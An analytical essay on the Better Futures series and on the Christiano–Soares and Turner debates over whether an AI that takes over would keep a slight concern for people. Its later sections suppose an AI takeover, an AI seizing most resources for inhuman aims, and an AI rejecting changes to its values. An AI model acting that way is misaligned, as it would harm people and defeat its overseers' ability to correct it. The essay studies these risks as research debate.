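In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine how value depends on resources. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1. A future worth 0.5 is as good as an even gamble between extinction and that best future. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

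| If value … | A certain 1% of resources | A 1% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to resources | 0.01 at most | 0.01 at most |
| levels off long before people have 1% | Close to 1 | About 0.01 |
| rises in proportion, and people use resources 3% as well as possible | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The choice between multiplying and drawing lots thus makes a great difference if value levels off and none if it doesn't. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so 1% is 200 million. A person who thinks that one thriving solar system is nearly as good as a billion should be very satisfied with that, while a person who thinks value is proportional to the number of galaxies would say that 99% of the possible value has been lost.

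The 3% in the last row comes from a simple model of why good futures may need a precise arrangement. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A single low factor makes the whole product low. For example, the six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

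The model assumes that the factors are independent, which seems too pessimistic for people who think carefully about their choices. A society that reflects well on freedom will probably reflect well on happiness too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones, and cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. Remembered intensity is weak evidence of what future minds could experience, but the general argument doesn't depend on the survey. If people are unsure how good the best arrangements are, their expectations already include some that are far better than the rest.

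Many people will feel that value must level off. Offered a happy, free and peaceful solar system for certain, or a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, most would take the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse share the intuition but think it is mistaken, because views that fit it run into trouble:

- If value levels off for the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast and contains other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to reach the flat part of the curve. Value is then nearly proportional to resources after all.
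- If it levels off for humanity's own contribution, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny proportion of bad can spoil a huge future. Suppose a single happy solar system is worth half the maximum. In a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, one star's worth of misery is enough to keep the future from being mostly great.
- If good and bad things cancel before the levelling off, the view is more forgiving. But when huge amounts of each nearly cancel, adding one happy solar system can move the future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

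The second view affects the allocation example most. If any of the AI's simulations contain beings that suffer, what it does with its 99% could matter more than what people do with their 1%.

In the online discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, one critic proposed multiplying the average person's welfare by a function of population that levels off. Adding one more happy solar system then barely changes the total, which avoids the sudden jump. The response was that this works, but the view would still have to concern only humanity's contribution, and would probably favour near-term extinction, since very bad futures could be much worse than the best ones are good. Another critic noted that if value is the product of very many factors, fixing one of them still leaves a future worth almost nothing, so more is at stake in worlds where good results come more easily.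 The response was that this holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for five.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only moral views that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and they acknowledge that one of these, completeness, is a substantial assumption. Someone with preferential gaps might judge a small, free society to be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as a vast, blissful one. For that person, there may be no single best future, and so no answer to what fraction of its value 1% of resources would secure.

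In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Today's world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that.

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Convergence and Compromise* that very few ways of shaping metal make an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. They doubt that most people will converge on the right values, but think that a minority who want to do good could achieve a lot by trading. Most of the people who share the 1% might gladly give up distant galaxies in return for comfortable lives near home. Threats are the main danger, since someone could extort concessions by threatening to create whatever the minority most wants to prevent. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value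 of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it might be, and the essay's arguments substantially changed his view.

### Would an AI keep a slight concern for people?

The 0.01 in the example was an assumption. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argued that an AI won't care about people just because caring about others seems broad-minded. He would welcome a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand, but that wish is a human value. Even if people wish an alien ant-queen well, that doesn't make her wish them well in return.

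Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that narrow point but disputed the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and objected to people treating death as near certain.

Christiano argued that humans, the only example so far of very intelligent minds, care slightly about weaker creatures. He thought they would collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to what such creatures want. Humans have many loosely connected motives, and the more motives an AI has, the more likely it is that some small part of them is kind. Training would hardly penalise a concern that used a trillionth of the AI's resources, and might even encourage one, since developers train models to imitate people and to be helpful.

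A trillionth of 10²² stars is 10 billion stars. That would be ample for everyone alive today, but if value is proportional to resources, it is worth a trillionth of the best future. Christiano and Soares could therefore disagree completely about whether people would survive an AI takeover and still agree that it would waste nearly all of the future's potential value.

Christiano measured an AI's kindness by the share of resources it would spend on weaker agents, the weight it gives them, and the fraction of its parts that are kind. These measures match if the AI multiplies its values together. If it adds them, with constant returns to resources, a weight of a trillionth produces a share of zero. His conclusion that slight kindness would be enough to keep people alive still holds for a weighted sum if the AI's concern for them is easy to satisfy, because keeping people alive on one planet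 takes a tiny share of the universe's resources.

Soares questioned what the AI would care about. It might grant people's wishes, with results that only the most careful people would survive. It might also find something close to helping people that it liked better. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes asking, and that a kind person tries something else if the creatures hate the proposed help. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them.

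Others in the discussion doubted that kindness would survive long reflection, because an AI might decide it had no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. A defender answered that an AI with any kindness would avoid a line of thought it could see leading somewhere horrifying. But this holds only if the AI would find the result horrifying too, and it might not.

Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part cruelty. Christiano thought an AI could plausibly have wishes that conflict with people's, and said he was disputing only the prediction of indifference. On a view that counts good and bad separately, 10 billion stars' worth of cruelty would outweigh any amount of kindness.

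Slight concern for people may also fail to protect them when sparing them means giving up much of what the AI wants. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a commenter asks how many of your children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. An AI that could turn all matter into things it loves might see people as you would see that dog. This objection is strong while Earth holds most of the resources within the AI's reach, but becomes weak once the AI can reach other stars.

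Christiano's position on confidence is stronger. One example of a kind species isn't enough to show that AI systems will be kind, and listing the ways in which human history was unusual doesn't establish that they almost certainly won't be. Soares is right that survival under an AI's idea of kindness could still be grim.

### When partly aligned influences are enough

Turner made a more hopeful argument from shard theory in 2022. If your liking for sweets consists of thousands of small influences, such as reaching for a sweet when you see one, you would still like sweets after losing the influence that makes you salivate at the word "candy". He argued that an AI's concern for people likewise need not be perfect to shape its decisions.

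A perfect specification matters when an AI searches for whatever plan gets the highest score from some evaluator. In Turner's example, a mother could make her child care about being judged hard-working, or about working hard. A child who wants to be judged hard-working has a reason to look for plans that fool the mother, so her judgement has to withstand every trick the child can think of. If the child cares about working hard instead, they have no reason to fool her and will avoid trains of thought that would lead to laziness. Likewise, an AI that cares about people would not look for a strange situation that technically satisfied its concern.

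This removes one source of fragility, but it doesn't settle how an AI divides resources. One critic pointed out that an AI with imperfect values may still fight people for resources to use for its inhuman aims, even if it has no evaluator to fool. Another asked what would stop an AI from wasting most of the universe on influences that nobody shares. Turner conceded that the outcome for people might depend very sensitively on how an AI's influences combine, and that getting this right might be hard. He still thought an AI with many influences was safer than a single maximiser, because when more interests bargain over its decisions, some of them are more likely to be good.

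In the allocation example, Turner's argument supports the quality of the concern but not its weight. An influence can survive losing a few of its parts and still be outweighed in every decision by one 99 times as strong. Bargaining might help if each influence could veto plans, but a commenter who raised this possibility thought it depended on many assumptions, including that the influences are very intelligent.

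The same difficulty arises when an AI reflects on its values. Turner replied to Soares, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, that an AI that mainly cares about diamonds would reject any change to its values that led to fewer diamonds. He assumed that the diamond influence was already strong when the AI's influences merged. An AI that mainly cares about simulations would have the same reason to reject a change that favoured people.

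*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether an AI has to make the allocation. It argues that developers don't need systems with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme, especially while those systems have intermediate abilities. An AI that finishes its queue of simulations and leaves other decisions to the firm can have quite alien motives without people losing much of the future, but its weights and how it combines them start to matter if it later takes control of everything.
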